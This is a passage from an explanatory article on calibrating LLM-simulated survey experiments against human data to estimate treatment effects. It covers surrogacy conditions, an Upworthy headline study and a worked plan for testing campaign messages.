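The next step is to run the larger simulated experiment, replace every simulated answer with the corresponding value of μ, and subtract the control average from the treatment average. It doesn't matter if the model exaggerates every answer or uses the scale oddly, because μ converts its answers into human ones.

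The result equals the human ATE if two conditions hold. Under surrogacy, a person's characteristics and simulated answer contain everything that the treatment could tell us about the average real answer. With W for the treatment,

E[Y | W, X, Y*] = E[Y | X, Y*]

Comparability means that the relation between simulated and real answers is the same in the new simulation as in the human data, and that the human data include people whose characteristics and simulated answers are similar to those in the new simulation.

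Matching untreated answers does not guarantee surrogacy. In the earlier example, a message raises group A's support for a policy from 30% to 50%. The survey-file simulator assigns a "no" to the 70% who do not support the policy without the message. If the message turns no supporters against the policy, 29% of the people assigned a "no" support it with the message. Treatment then predicts real answers among people with the same simulated answer, so surrogacy fails. Calibration cannot correct this because the simulated answers are the same in both conditions, which makes the calibrated effect zero.

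Matching the shares in both conditions is not enough either. Suppose real and simulated support both rise from 50% to 60%, but the simulated answers are unrelated to the real ones within each condition. The raw simulated effect of ten points is correct. But if the researcher pools two equally large conditions to estimate μ, real support is only about one point higher among people with a simulated "yes" than among those with a simulated "no". Because simulated support rises by ten points, the calibrated effect is 10% of that one point, or about 0.1 points instead of ten.

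The trouble in this case is that a single simulated answer is so noisy. Persson and colleagues recommend averaging several answers from the same persona in the same condition. With enough of them, every treated person's score approaches 0.60 and every untreated person's 0.50, and calibration recovers the ten points. In a simple linear model, noise multiplies the calibrated effect by

R = s² / (s² + e² / K)

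where s² is the variance of the personas' average answers that their characteristics do not explain, e² is the variance of repeated answers from one persona, and K is the number of answers averaged. If s² and e² are equal, one answer per persona recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%.

Persson and colleagues tried the method on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini estimated the share of readers who would click on each headline, and the researchers averaged ten estimates:

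| Source | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncalibrated | −0.045 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 |
| Calibration with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 |

The uncalibrated model recovered 39% of the human effect. The two flexible methods recovered 62% and 68%, and chance could explain the remaining gaps. Unlike most of the earlier simulations, this one underestimated the effect, so no single divisor would correct them all. The calibration data came from other Upworthy tests of the same period, including tests of question headlines. The result is therefore encouraging for new examples of a familiar treatment, but it doesn't show whether calibration would work for an unfamiliar one.

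Researchers can test surrogacy on past treatments. They estimate μ on one part of the human data, then check on another part whether the average remaining error in each condition is zero. A clear departure from zero counts against surrogacy, or against the way they estimated μ. A pass shows only that the test found no problem with those treatments. Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that can arise when the two samples contain different people or different simulated answers. For the headlines, the limit was 3.3, which is uninformative because click rates lie between 0 and 1, so no estimate of this effect could be wrong by more than 2.

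Persson and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on customers' ordinary behaviour can make simulated customers more realistic without teaching the model how customers respond to a change. Records of past experiments are more useful for training, particularly if the new treatment resembles the old ones. But a new message may affect people in a way that the simulated answers do not reflect, so researchers still need a human pilot. The size of the pilot depends on how serious a wrong decision would be, how much each participant costs and how unusual the treatment is.

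### With and without a benchmark

Li and Ji propose a three-step diagnosis for simulated experiments. The researcher first measures the error in the answers and the error in the effects on the same simulations, then identifies the outcomes, treatments, prompts and populations for which the two errors diverge. Finally, the researcher changes the inputs, for example by reversing a message's argument, to look for possible causes.

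The second step matters because the two errors can have different sources. In the climate simulations, the type of outcome accounted for 93% to 95% of the variation in individual error, and the prompting method for less than 1%. But the prompting method and its interaction with the type of outcome accounted for 21% to 65% of the variation in ATE error. Checking only individual errors would have suggested that the prompting method hardly mattered.

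What a researcher can do next depends on the human evidence:

| Human evidence | Li and Ji's advice | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on the same treatments | Compare simulated and human ATEs, and calibrate where the data allow it | Whether the accuracy extends to other treatments |
| Experiments with similar scenarios or similar ways of persuading people | Calibrate against these, or run a small human pilot | Whether the new treatment has the same error |
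| None | Change the treatment text and check that the answers change coherently | The direction and size of the human effect |

The test in the last row offers very little protection. GPT-4o-mini roughly passed it for attitudes in the climate simulations, despite its large overestimates. Li and Ji advise researchers without a human benchmark to use simulated effects only to form hypotheses and choose which designs to test on people. They also recommend reporting results separately for attitudes and behaviour, and for each way of persuading people, because an average can hide a large error in one of them.

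### A plan for one campaign

Suppose the zoning campaign has ten new messages and wants to know which one raises support most, by how much, and whether that message works better on renters than on homeowners. Before simulating anything, the campaign should write down the model version, the prompts and the accuracy it requires for each question.

The campaign then needs past human experiments on similar messages, preferably with results that appeared after the model's training ended. With 40 experiments, it could use 20 to choose a prompt and estimate how much to shrink the simulated effects, then test the final procedure once on the other 20. It should keep all the participants from an experiment in the same half. Otherwise, it would already know how some of the test messages had worked.

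A campaign with a large archive of untested messages can also test a random sample of them on people, much as Manning and Horton did with a defined set of scenarios. The model's accuracy on this sample then estimates its accuracy on the rest of the archive, within a margin of error that the campaign can calculate, even if the model has memorized some of the messages.

For effect size, the simulation should have a lower mean squared error on the 20 test experiments than two simple rules: predicting no effect, and predicting the average effect from the first 20 experiments. Part of the error will come from noise in the human results. With 2,000 participants per experiment and support near 30%, the standard error of a human effect is about two points, so the campaign should subtract the average squared standard error from the mean squared error before judging the simulation.

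For the subgroup test, the campaign subtracts the effect among homeowners from the effect among renters in each experiment, once in the human data and once in the simulation. The human difference has a standard error of about four points when the groups are equally large, so one experiment shows little. Across 20 experiments, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.9 points. If the human differences are all close to zero, the test cannot show whether the simulation would detect a real difference.

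The campaign should repeat every simulation with perhaps five wordings of the instructions that contain the same information, using each wording in both conditions. If the estimated effect of a message ranges from one point to eight across wordings, the average is still an unreliable basis for a decision. Asking the simulated respondents a few questions that the message should not affect, such as whether they rent, will help detect user drift.

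The margin of error should depend mainly on the number of personas, not on the number of calls to the model. With P personas, each answering K times in each condition, the squared standard error of the simulated effect is

SE² = σ_τ² / P + 2 × σ_w² / (P × K)

where σ_τ is the standard deviation of the effect across personas, and σ_w is that of repeated answers from one persona. Take 200 personas with 500 answers each per condition, and let σ_τ be 15 points and σ_w 40 points. The standard error is about 1.1 points. An analyst who treated the 100,000 answers in each condition as 100,000 different people would get about 0.2. Further calls reduce only the second term, which is already tiny.

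Even the correct standard error describes only the simulated population. The errors on the 20 test experiments better show how far simulated effects are from those in people. If these errors are typically three points after correcting for noise, a predicted effect of four points means that the real effect is probably between zero and eight.

The campaign can then test the two most promising messages on people, alongside a control group. Estimating an effect to within three points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 people per condition. Adding simulated answers that have a correlation of 0.35 with the human answers reduces this to about 1,600. Estimating the difference in effect between renters and homeowners with the same precision takes four times as many people. If the simulation has failed the subgroup test and the campaign cannot afford that many participants, it should choose its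 audience on other grounds, such as the cost of reaching each group.
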